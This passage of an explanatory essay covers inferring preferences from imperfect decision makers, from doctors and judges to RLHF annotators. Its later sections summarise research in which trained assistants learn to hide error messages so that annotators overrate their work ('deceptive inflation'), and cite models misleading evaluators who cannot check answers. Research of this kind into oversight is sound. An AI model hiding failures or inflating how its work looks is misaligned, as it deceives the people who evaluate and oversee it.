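- In three 8 × 4 grids, a simulated person could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1, with a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. She either underestimated that chance or discounted too steeply. The observer assumed neither bias and chose among 64 values of the goal's reward between 1 and 4.
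- In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, the observer inferred the position of the landing pad from 10,000 observations. The simulated players misjudged the effect of engine power or had not finished learning the game.
- Ten people played a version of Lunar Lander. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate their pooled play, then moved the observer's model step by step from near-optimal play to this imitation.

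In all three experiments, the reward error shrank as the model came closer to the actual behaviour, and no small model error led to a very large reward error. The experiment with people is the most relevant because nobody designed their mistakes, such as their tendency to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. But each experiment inferred only a single number. The improved models in the last one were also mixtures of near-optimal play and the imitation itself, so each improvement moved the model directly towards the actual behaviour, whereas a researcher who improves a model by guesswork may correct one mistake and add another.

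Boltzmann choice is a common assumption in practice, but it can cause large errors when it is wrong. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, assuming it for people with other biases harmed the inference far more than the differences between those biases did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to the nearer of two rewards because she cannot see the other. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the nearer reward must be almost as good as the farther one, or better.

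### Why the results do not conflict

The bakery example violates Hong and colleagues' assumptions because reward shaping never changes the probability of any action in the observer's model. The fit is therefore flat in that direction, and κ would have to be zero. Hong and colleagues assume that one θ fits best, which excludes such directions. Skalse and Abate's counterexamples for the discount factor and the transition probabilities consist entirely of such directions.

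If an observer knows almost nothing about the form of the reward function, a small modelling error can cause an arbitrarily large mistake in the inferred reward. But if only a few quantities are unknown, and each visibly affects behaviour, the mistake stays in proportion to the modelling error. Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters can be misleading, because two reward functions with similar parameters may still rank policies in opposite orders. This objection matters less when a parameter has a fixed meaning, such as the position of a landing pad.

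The doctor's c is also such a quantity. But a proportionate error can still be large when the model is badly wrong, and using a hypothesis class that includes a test the doctor ignores is not a small modelling error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also cites earlier work in which a wrong assumption about the options a person chooses from was sometimes catastrophic for the inference.

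### Checking the model against the decisions

The observer can first check whether any value of c fits all the decisions. This check exposed the wrong reading of the doctor who ignores a test. But a single slip by the decision maker can leave no value that fits, even when the observer assumes the right hypothesis class. Some value can also fit when the class is wrong, as always happens with the doctor who halves the odds.

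The check is weaker for more flexible models, because a perfect fit is evidence for a model only if the model could have failed to fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a maximum-entropy model can exactly fit any behaviour in which every action has positive probability. It does so if the reward of each action is the logarithm of that action's probability. If a walker goes to the bakery on 90% of days and straight home on 10%, rewards of log 0.9 and log 0.1 reproduce this perfectly, whatever her real reasons are.

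To check for overfitting, the observer can next fit the model to some of the decisions and predict the others. To detect a wrong class, the observer should compare predictions with decisions separately for each kind of patient. For the doctor who ignores the test, the Boltzmann model fitted to q predicts 75% of decisions about new patients correctly, but it is wrong about every patient of two particular kinds and right about all the others. No such comparison can detect a wrong class that reproduces the doctor's decisions perfectly, as in the example of the ECG and blood-test doctors.

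Another check is whether the estimate of c stays the same when the mix of patients changes. Suppose the doctor who ignores the test moves to a hospital where only 20% of tests are positive at each symptom level, and adapts her rule to the patients there. The average risks at the four levels are now 0.07, 0.18, 0.32 and 0.58, so with c = 0.4 she treats only level 4. The table shows the conclusions of two observers, one who knows that she ignores the test and one who assumes that she uses it and picks the threshold on q that leaves the fewest decisions unexplained.

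| Hospital | Knows she ignores the test | Assumes she uses the test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of tests positive | c in (0.30, 0.50] | c in (0.15, 0.20] |
| 20% of tests positive | c in (0.32, 0.58] | c in (0.20, 0.50] |

The two ranges from the correct class overlap, and together they narrow c to (0.32, 0.50]. The ranges from the wrong class don't overlap, so the observer should suspect the model, though the doctor may instead have kept her old rule out of habit, or treatment may have different costs at the new hospital. This check can also miss a wrong model. A doctor who halves the odds starts to treat at q ≈ 0.57 in both hospitals, so the observer's estimate of c is stable but wrong.

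Finally, the observer can fit rival classes. If several fit equally well and imply similar values of c, it doesn't matter much which is right. If they imply different values, the observer should report all of them. This is the only check that can raise a doubt about the doctor who halves the odds, and it can do so only if the observer includes halved odds among the rivals. Settling the doubt takes evidence from outside the record, such as the exam with known payoffs.

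### When the records leave out the outcomes

All these checks rely on case probabilities, which the observer usually has to estimate from past outcomes. Those outcomes are often available for only one of the two decisions. A court can see whether a released defendant comes back for trial, but not whether a detained one would have done so. A hospital may never learn whether a patient it sent home was having a heart attack.

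Suppose the hospital records outcomes only for treated patients. The doctor who ignores the test treats only patients at symptom levels 3 and 4, so the observer can calculate that q_H is 0.50 and 0.70 at those levels, and that c is at most 0.50. The observer has no outcomes for levels 1 and 2, and so no lower limit on c. The doctor may be reluctant to treat, or she may think that a missed heart attack is a hundred times as bad as a needless treatment and correctly believe that hardly anyone at level 2 is having one.

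Data from other decision makers can help to estimate the missing outcomes. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants who look alike in the records, and 14 of them miss their court date. The risk for the whole group is then between 14%, if none of the other 30 would have missed it, and 44%, if all of them would have. If cases are assigned to judges at random, and a more lenient judge releases 90 of 100 such defendants, of whom 22 miss their date, the risk for the group must be between 22% and 32%. So between 8 and 18 of the strict judge's 30 detained defendants (27% to 60%) would have missed their date.

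*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) builds an econometric test on bounds of this kind. The test checks whether any preference could explain a judge's decisions if the judge's predictions were accurate. It allows for the judge knowing things that the records leave out, but the analyst must assume that some recorded characteristics affect only the risk, not how the judge weighs the two errors.

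A judge who predicts accurately releases defendants whose risk of missing court is below some threshold and detains those above it. If the same threshold applies to two groups, the released defendants in one group cannot miss court at a higher rate than the detained defendants in the other would have. Suppose 20% of the younger defendants a judge releases miss their court date, while the bounds show that at most 15% of the older defendants the judge detains would have missed theirs. With accurate predictions, the threshold would have to be at least 20% to explain the releases and at most 15% to explain the detentions, so if the judge applies the same threshold to both groups, some of the predictions must be wrong.

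The test indicates that at least 20% of judges making pretrial release decisions in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The true share may be higher because the test detects only mistakes that no threshold can explain, so a judge who estimated every defendant's odds of misconduct at half their true value would pass. The test also does not identify a judge's hypothesis class, although when a judge fails a comparison between two groups, the way the groups differ suggests which characteristics the judge overlooks or misjudges.

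### Comparing c between groups

If a doctor weighs the two errors differently for different patients, the observer can split the record by patient group and estimate c for each. Laidlaw and Russell propose this as a test of fairness. Suppose an optimal doctor has c = 0.3 for insured patients and c = 0.5 for uninsured ones. The doctor will treat an insured patient whose risk is 0.4, but not an uninsured patient with the same risk.

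Comparing how often treated patients turn out to be ill is the more obvious test, but it can mislead. Suppose the doctor uses the threshold c = 0.4 for everybody. Half of the insured patients she treats have a risk of 0.5 and the other half 0.9, while all the uninsured patients she treats have a risk of 0.5. Then 70% of treated insured patients are having a heart attack, compared with 50% of treated uninsured ones, although her threshold is the same. Estimating the threshold directly avoids this problem, which is known as infra-marginality.

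Their Lemma 5.2 connects c to group calibration, a standard criterion. A rule meets it if it amounts to a cut-off on some score, and patients with the same score have the same risk regardless of group. If an optimal doctor's c is the same for every group, her rule meets the criterion, because q is such a score.

The lemma also states the converse: if c differs, and some patients have a q between the two values, the rule fails. This seems to need a further condition, because the definition allows a very coarse score. Suppose the doctor with c = 0.3 and c = 0.5 sees these patients:

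| | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Insured | Half at q = 0.4, half at q = 0.8 | All at q = 0.2 |
| Uninsured | All at q = 0.6 | Half at q = 0, half at q = 0.4 |

If the score is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, the risk is 0.6 at a score of 1 and 0.2 at a score of 0 in both groups. The rule meets the criterion as written, even though it treats insured patients with q = 0.4 but not uninsured patients with the same q. Comparing c between the groups reveals this difference.

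The lemma assumes an optimal doctor, but a doctor who ignores a feature can appear to have different preferences for different groups when her preferences are the same for everyone. Suppose a doctor adds up symptoms and uses one cut-off for all patients. She overlooks that uninsured patients tend to come in later, so the same symptoms mean a higher risk of a heart attack. At her cut-off, the risk is 0.3 for insured patients and 0.5 for uninsured ones. An observer who assumes she is optimal finds a c that fits perfectly within each group, and concludes that she considers a missed heart attack 2.3 times as bad as a needless treatment if the patient is insured, but only equally bad if not. If her class contains only rules that ignore insurance, the observer should instead infer c from the average risk at the cut-off. With equal numbers of both groups there, the average is 0.4, so her c is 0.4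 for everyone.

Uninsured patients are worse off under either explanation, since they go untreated at risks at which insured patients get treatment. But the remedies differ, because telling the doctor about the difference in risk would lead her to lower her cut-off for uninsured patients if she had overlooked it, but not if she cares less about those patients.

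## Human comparisons used to train language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators compare a language model's answers. RLHF fits a reward function to these comparisons, so it also needs a behavioural model of the annotators.

### The comparison model

The usual assumption is the Boltzmann model, applied to pairs. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, an annotator prefers the first with probability

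P(prefers 1) = logistic(β(r₁ − r₂)),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). With β = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, on which most reward modelling rests, according to a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward function is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, and the developer adjusts it until the annotators' recorded choices are as probable as possible. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward function, but it assumes the same formula.)

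Suppose annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2 in 75% of cases. The odds are 3 to 1, so β(r₁ − r₂) = log 3 ≈ 1.10. The difference in reward is 1.10 if β is 1 and 0.55 if β is 2. Doubling β halves the difference for every other pair too, so no number of comparisons can separate β from the scale of the rewards. We could identify a Boltzmann doctor's β only because we had scaled her two costs to add up to 1, and the quality of a text has no such natural unit.

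If β is the same for all comparisons, the unknown scale does little harm. After fitting the reward, the developer trains the language model to maximise it, minus a penalty of τ times the KL divergence from the model's earlier behaviour. In the ideal solution, the odds of giving answer 1 rather than answer 2 change by a factor of

exp((r₁ − r₂)/τ).

Halving β doubles every difference in reward, and doubling τ cancels this out, so the developer can set β to 1 and tune τ by trial. Training can also amplify a majority. If three quarters of the annotators prefer one answer to another, the difference in reward is 1.10. Training then multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by 3 when τ = 1, and by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, when τ = 0.1. With the lower τ, the language model almost always gives the majority's answer.

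### A separate β for each annotator

Annotators differ in how careful they are, so assuming a single β for all of them can rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5. A careful annotator with β = 4 compares A with B and prefers B 98% of the time. A hasty one with β = 1 compares A with C and prefers C 82% of the time. A developer who assumes that both have β = 1 infers rewards of 4 for B and 1.5 for C, and ranks B above C. Using the right β for each annotator recovers the true rewards of 1 and 1.5.

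The developer can learn that one annotator's β is four times the other's only if both judge some of the same pairs. If two answers differ in reward by 0.5, the careful annotator picks the better one 88% of the time and the hasty annotator does so 62% of the time. The log-odds are 2 and 0.5, which gives the ratio of 4, but the overall scale remains unknown.

An annotator who usually picks the worse answer has a negative β. Reversing the sign of every β and every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, as with the doctor who wants the wrong treatment and always picks the option she likes least. The developer therefore has to assume that at least one annotator is right more often than not.

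A model with one β per annotator still treats each person as equally reliable on every topic. Liu and colleagues point out that someone may be very reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others, and they describe models in which β varies with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. In all of these models, annotators choose the better answer in any pair more often than the worse one, as long as β is positive.

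### When most annotators make the same mistake

In a well-known puzzle, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

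Suppose that 3 of 4 annotators prefer an answer that commits this fallacy. The probability of choosing the correct answer is 0.25, so

β(r_correct − r_biased) = log(0.25/0.75) ≈ −1.10.

The correct answer gets the lower reward for any positive β, and a smaller β makes the difference larger.

Giving each annotator a separate β doesn't help if this kind of question misleads nearly all of them. Each may be right on 90% of ordinary questions and so have a positive β overall. Using a negative β for the misleading questions would restore the right order, but the developer would have to know which questions those are. The ECG example had the same problem, since the Boltzmann model could describe how often the doctor departed from the best decision but not that her errors were systematic.

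### Weighting each comparison by its likely bias

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β differ from one comparison to the next. A second language model, the judge, reads the prompt, both answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

β = logistic(k(θ − D)),

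where θ is a threshold and k determines how sharply β falls around it. In their larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

We can work out when this is enough for a single pair that many annotators judge. Let d be the reward of the correct answer minus the reward of the biased one. For every annotator who chooses correctly, with β_u, three choose the biased answer, with β_b. The fitted d minimises

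L(d) = log(1 + exp(−β_u d)) + 3 log(1 + exp(β_b d)).

This function is convex, and its slope at d = 0 is (3β_b − β_u)/2. The minimum is at a positive d exactly when that slope is negative, which means that

β_u > 3β_b.

The β of the unbiased choices must therefore be more than three times that of the biased ones. If β is 0.95 for the unbiased choices and 0.05 for the biased ones, the ratio is 19 and the fitted d is about 2.6 in favour of the correct answer. With five biased choices for every unbiased one, the ratio would have to exceed 5.

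Because k is large, a small difference between the judge's estimates can be enough to outweigh the biased majority. If the two values of D are equally far above and below 0.40, they need to differ by only about 0.07. But if they are 0.1 and 0.3, both choices get a β close to 1, and the biased majority still wins.

Horter and colleagues tried setting β according to how likely the question is to mislead people, regardless of which answer the annotator chose. The trained model then gave the correct answer 9.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% for a fixed β of 1. The condition also explains this result, because both choices on a question get the same β and so the ratio is always 1.

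Horter and colleagues used two datasets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 test cases on 29 biases after they removed those on stereotyping. They reduced each question to one correct and one biased answer. They then simulated the annotators rather than using human ones, marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one.

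The judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking for BRU and the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct for CogBias. For each bias in CogBias, they used 20 labelled examples to check whether the judge tended to get the direction wrong, and reversed its scores if it did. They then trained a reward model and used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model answered the CogBias test questions correctly. Before any of this training, Mistral-7B answered 42.4% of them correctly.

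| Biased choices per correct choice | Fixed β = 1 | β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β and three of every four annotators choosing wrongly, the model was right far less than 25% of the time, as one would expect if training amplifies the majority. Other fixed values and random values of β did no better than β = 1. On BRU, the method reached 49.2%, well above the results with fixed β. This was 8.3 percentage points better than the model before training, but with only 21 test questions the improvement was not statistically significant. Performance on TruthfulQA, an unrelated test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, hardly changed.

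These results show that a judge can override biased annotators, but not that the method extracts the annotators' true preferences. With one biased choice per correct choice, the simulated annotators pick each answer equally often, so their choices carry no information about which answer is correct. All of the improvement must come from the judge and the labelled examples used to set it up. In this case the condition for success is β_u > β_b, which holds whenever the judge gives the biased choice the higher D. The judge did so for 82.2% of validation pairs, close to the 82.7% of test questions that the trained model answered correctly. Horter and colleagues did not compare their method with a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, a comparison that would show whether the annotators added anything.

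The results for individual biases show the same pattern. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 biases that the judge recognised in more than 85% of pairs. It rose by at most one point for the four that the judge recognised in less than 55%. A model that is right 1.8% of the time can hardly get worse, though Horter and colleagues take some comfort in finding that a poor judge did no further damage.

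They also added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell to 57%, then recalculated β without training new models. On average, the changes in β still helped more than they harmed. This doesn't guarantee the right order for each pair, which still requires a factor of more than 3 at a 3-to-1 ratio.

The method may be more useful with real annotators, who are presumably right about most questions and share a bias on some. But every question in these experiments had a correct answer, and many RLHF comparisons have none. If 3 of 4 people prefer the shorter of two poems, a judge that attributes this to a bias is replacing their preference with its own judgment.

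This β also can't serve as a behavioural model. The probabilities of the two possible choices should add up to 1, but here they don't, because β depends on which choice the annotator made. In the example with d ≈ 2.6, the formula gives a probability of 0.92 for the correct choice and 0.47 for the biased one. β therefore works as a weight on evidence, not a description of how people choose.

### Annotators who cannot see everything

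An annotator may also reason well from incomplete information. For example, a language model acting as a software assistant may run many commands in the background while the annotator sees only a log. This is similar to the doctor who ignores a test, except that the annotator cannot see the missing information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF learns from such annotators.

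Their annotator sees an observation o (the log) and forms a belief about what happened, which is a probability for each possible sequence of events. She then compares the expected returns, where the return is the total reward of a sequence. The comparison model becomes

P(prefers 1) = logistic(β(E[return given o₁] − E[return given o₂])).

Like q_H in the doctor example, these expectations average over what the person doesn't take into account. For the doctor we averaged over the true distribution of patients, but here we average over the annotator's belief, which may be wrong.

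In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the installation works half the time. Success is worth 2, a failure with a visible error −1, a failure with a hidden error −3, and not trying 0. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the installation fails and the assistant hides the error, the log is silent, as it would be if the assistant had not tried. When the annotator sees a silent log, she believes there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so she values the log at 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3.

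| What the assistant does | True expected return | How it looks to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 0.85 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.3 |

Standard RLHF assumes that annotators see everything, so it fits the right-hand column. This trains the assistant to hide errors whenever the annotator thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below one third. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on their own version of this problem, the agents switched to hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted.

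In *deceptive inflation*, the assistant appears to do better by making the annotator overestimate its work more than the best policy would. In *overjustification*, the assistant makes the annotator less likely to underestimate its work, but does the work less well as a result. An analogy is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

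Theorem 4.5 applies when each state always produces the same observation and RLHF selects a policy that looks best but is not truly optimal. Compared with any truly optimal policy that does not also look best, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. For any policy, the apparent return equals the true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The selected policy has a higher apparent return than the optimal one but a lower true return, so it must have a larger overestimate (deceptive inflation), a smaller underestimate (overjustification), or both.

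### What a known belief model recovers

If the developer knows exactly what the annotator believes about each log, unlimited comparisons determine the expected return of every log, up to a constant and scale. They do not determine the return of each sequence of events, because she judges a log by an average over all the sequences she thinks could have produced it.

In the software example, suppose the annotator thinks the assistant hid errors in half of the successful installations. Her choices are consistent with a value of 2 for both kinds of success, but equally consistent with −6 for a success with errors shown and 10 for one with errors hidden, since the average is still 2. With the second pair of values, installing with errors hidden has an expected return of 3.5, compared with −3.5 for showing them. The developer might therefore train the assistant to hide errors, even with the right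 model of the annotator.

In Theorem 5.2, Lang and colleagues describe exactly what remains unknown, which they call the *ambiguity*. It contains every change to the returns that a change in the reward function could produce without changing the annotator's expectation for any observation. This ambiguity can affect which policy is best, whereas the uncertainty about the reward function that comes from reward shaping doesn't under the usual conditions.

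The doctor who ignores a test was an easier case because only one number, c, was unknown, and the average risk at each symptom level was enough to find it. A reward function for a software assistant has many unknown values, and several of them may affect the annotator's choices only through the same average.

In another example, the ambiguity is zero. An assistant installs a program and can either log nothing on success or produce a long log that the annotator would prefer not to see. Her choices determine the returns because, unlike in the earlier example, a reward is attached to each state along the way, and any change to those rewards would change at least one of her averages.

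Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated settings, two for each example. Standard RLHF produced a suboptimal policy in all four, while accounting for the annotator's beliefs produced the optimal one in three. In the fourth, the remaining ambiguity led the assistant to hide errors. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful settings, and they attribute that success to luck. When no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. As alternatives to modelling beliefs, they suggest mixing in some costly evaluations in which annotators see everything, or letting annotators question the system about what it did.

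### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that an annotator thinks in terms of features, such as "the task is finished" or "errors were hidden", rather than assigning a probability to every possible sequence of commands, which she is unlikely to do. A sequence of events contains each feature to some degree, and its return is the sum of these degrees, weighted by how much she values each feature. When she evaluates an observation, she uses the degrees she believes are present.

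The motivating case is an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Annotators watched videos and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it. Standard RLHF then rewards the hand for being in front of the ball. A developer who knows what the annotators believed can instead interpret their approval as approval of grasping.

Suppose there are two features, "finished" and "errors hidden", and the annotator gives each observation a score directly. (Lang and Forré use scores in their main analysis for simplicity.)

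| What she believes | Her score |
|---|---|
| Finished, no errors hidden | 2 |
| Finished, errors hidden | −1 |

The developer can infer that finishing is worth 2 and hiding errors is worth −3. An unfinished task with hidden errors must then be worth −3, even though the evaluator has never judged such a case. Her beliefs about the two observations are as informative as true beliefs even if both are false, provided the developer knows what they are.

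If she never suspects a hidden error, her scores don't show how much she minds one. Their Theorem 2.11 generalizes this example. The developer can recover the return of every possible sequence if each sequence's true features are a weighted sum of features that she believes are present in some observations. The weights can be negative. In the example, subtracting the first row from the second leaves only the hidden error, which is the unfinished case, so its score is −1 − 2 = −3.

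Lang and Forré also relax the assumption that the developer knows her exact features. The developer can instead use a more flexible model that can represent every combination of returns and feedback the true model allows, as long as no ambiguity remains in the flexible model. This is similar to choosing a larger hypothesis class that contains the right one, and it has a similar risk, because a more flexible model may leave more preferences consistent with the same feedback. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but the idea is preliminary and they have not tested it.

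The problem they want to solve has already been observed. They cite experiments in which language models misled people who had too little time or expertise to check answers to questions or programming tasks, so these people overestimated how well the models had performed.

### What annotators believe the system can do

Annotators who see everything a system did may still disagree about it because they have different expectations of how it will behave in future. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff, with a reward of 10, or a longer safe road, with a reward of 8, and that falling off the cliff has a reward of −100. An annotator who thinks the car drives perfectly prefers the cliff road. One who thinks it has a 5% chance of falling values that road at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 and prefers the safe one. Both annotators have the same values, but if a reward model leaves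 out their beliefs, their different choices would be put down to different values or to noise.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the reward in the comparison formula with a measure of how much better each action is than the average result the annotator expects from the system in that situation. They prove, for noiseless choices in a simplified setting, that if her estimate of one action's value differs by δ from the estimate that would lead to the best training result, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

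One experiment used simulated annotators with correct or incorrect beliefs about how often an agent acted randomly in a 7 × 7 grid with two cliff squares. When half of the agent's actions were random, annotators who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for annotators who thought that none were. Correct beliefs also gave the best result when none or 30% of the actions were random. When 10% were random, however, annotators who assumed no randomness did better than those with correct beliefs (3.11 against 1.47).

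They tested whether such beliefs affect people's real choices. One group first watched a video of a car driving safely, a second watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one along the same route. All the driving in these pairs was legal.

Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 in each group. It included only answers that participants said they were extremely confident in. Participants who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the participants who had seen no introductory video.

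The result supports the idea that people's beliefs about a system affect how they judge it, though a video of crashes could also make people care more about safety in general. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and those who had seen it crash answered more negatively about it. This suggests that the video changed their beliefs, but doesn't rule out that it also changed their values. For a reward model, the two explanations differ in the same way as a doctor's estimate of a risk and her concern about it.

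Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators representative examples of the current system's behaviour before they judge it. They warn that a developer could choose misleading examples to steer the results. Even representative examples can become outdated, because the system changes as it learns from the annotators' choices.

### Whose judgement counts as an error

Every correction so far assumes that annotators' choices are imperfect readings of a reward that the developer is trying to find. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that their judgements can play three different roles:

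- *Extension.* Annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. A choice is wrong if the designers would have chosen differently.
- *Evidence.* Annotators provide information about something independent of the designers, such as whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive.
- *Authority.* Annotators have some right to decide how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the public might. Their choice counts because of who they are, even if the designers disagree.

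The meaning of the 3-to-1 majority depends on what the annotators were asked. If they were asked which statement about Linda is more probable, their answers are evidence about a fact, and the developer has good reason to discount a known fallacy. If they were asked how offensive most people would find a joke, their disagreement is itself the information the developer needs. If the developer asked a representative group to decide which of two policies the system should follow, giving the majority a low β amounts to discarding votes.

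Developers have also differed in how they select and instruct annotators. Coyne reports that OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, described the goal as alignment with the researchers' preferences. InstructGPT's developers screened annotators partly by their rate of agreement with the researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. For its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic mostly let annotators interpret those two words as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Both companies' methods may have changed since then. Screening by agreement can remove careless annotators, but it leaves in any bias that the researchers share.

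Coyne also warns that vague instructions may lead annotators to answer different questions. Suppose half of them choose the answer that best fits company policy and half choose the one they like better. If the first group prefers answer 1 in 90% of cases and the second in 20%, the overall rate is 55%. The comparison model then gives β(r₁ − r₂) ≈ 0.20, which suggests that annotators barely distinguish the answers, although each group has a clear preference. Changing β cannot recover either group's preference from the overall rate.

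A reward modeller can reply that the comparison formula does not specify whose reward r represents. Liu and colleagues list several possible targets, including an average across people, a separate reward for each group or person, and an aggregate that is robust to disagreement. Once the developer has chosen a target, a choice can be an error relative to it. When choices are used as evidence about that target, a behavioural model describes how the two are related. Even a representative group with real authority can judge only a small share of possible outputs, so the developer still needs a model to extend the group's decisions to the rest.

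This reply works better for some corrections than for others. Annotators who approved a log because it concealed a failure did not knowingly approve the failure, so a developer who accounts for what they could not see may respect their authority more than one who takes their choice literally. It is harder to defend a developer who tells fully informed annotators that their preference is a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only in situations where psychologists have long documented irrational decisions.

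The choice of target is also normative, and the comparisons cannot settle it. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into dimensions and deciding what role annotators should have in each. For example, a developer could correct for known fallacies when annotators judge factual accuracy, but record a representative group's answers to a contested moral question without correction.
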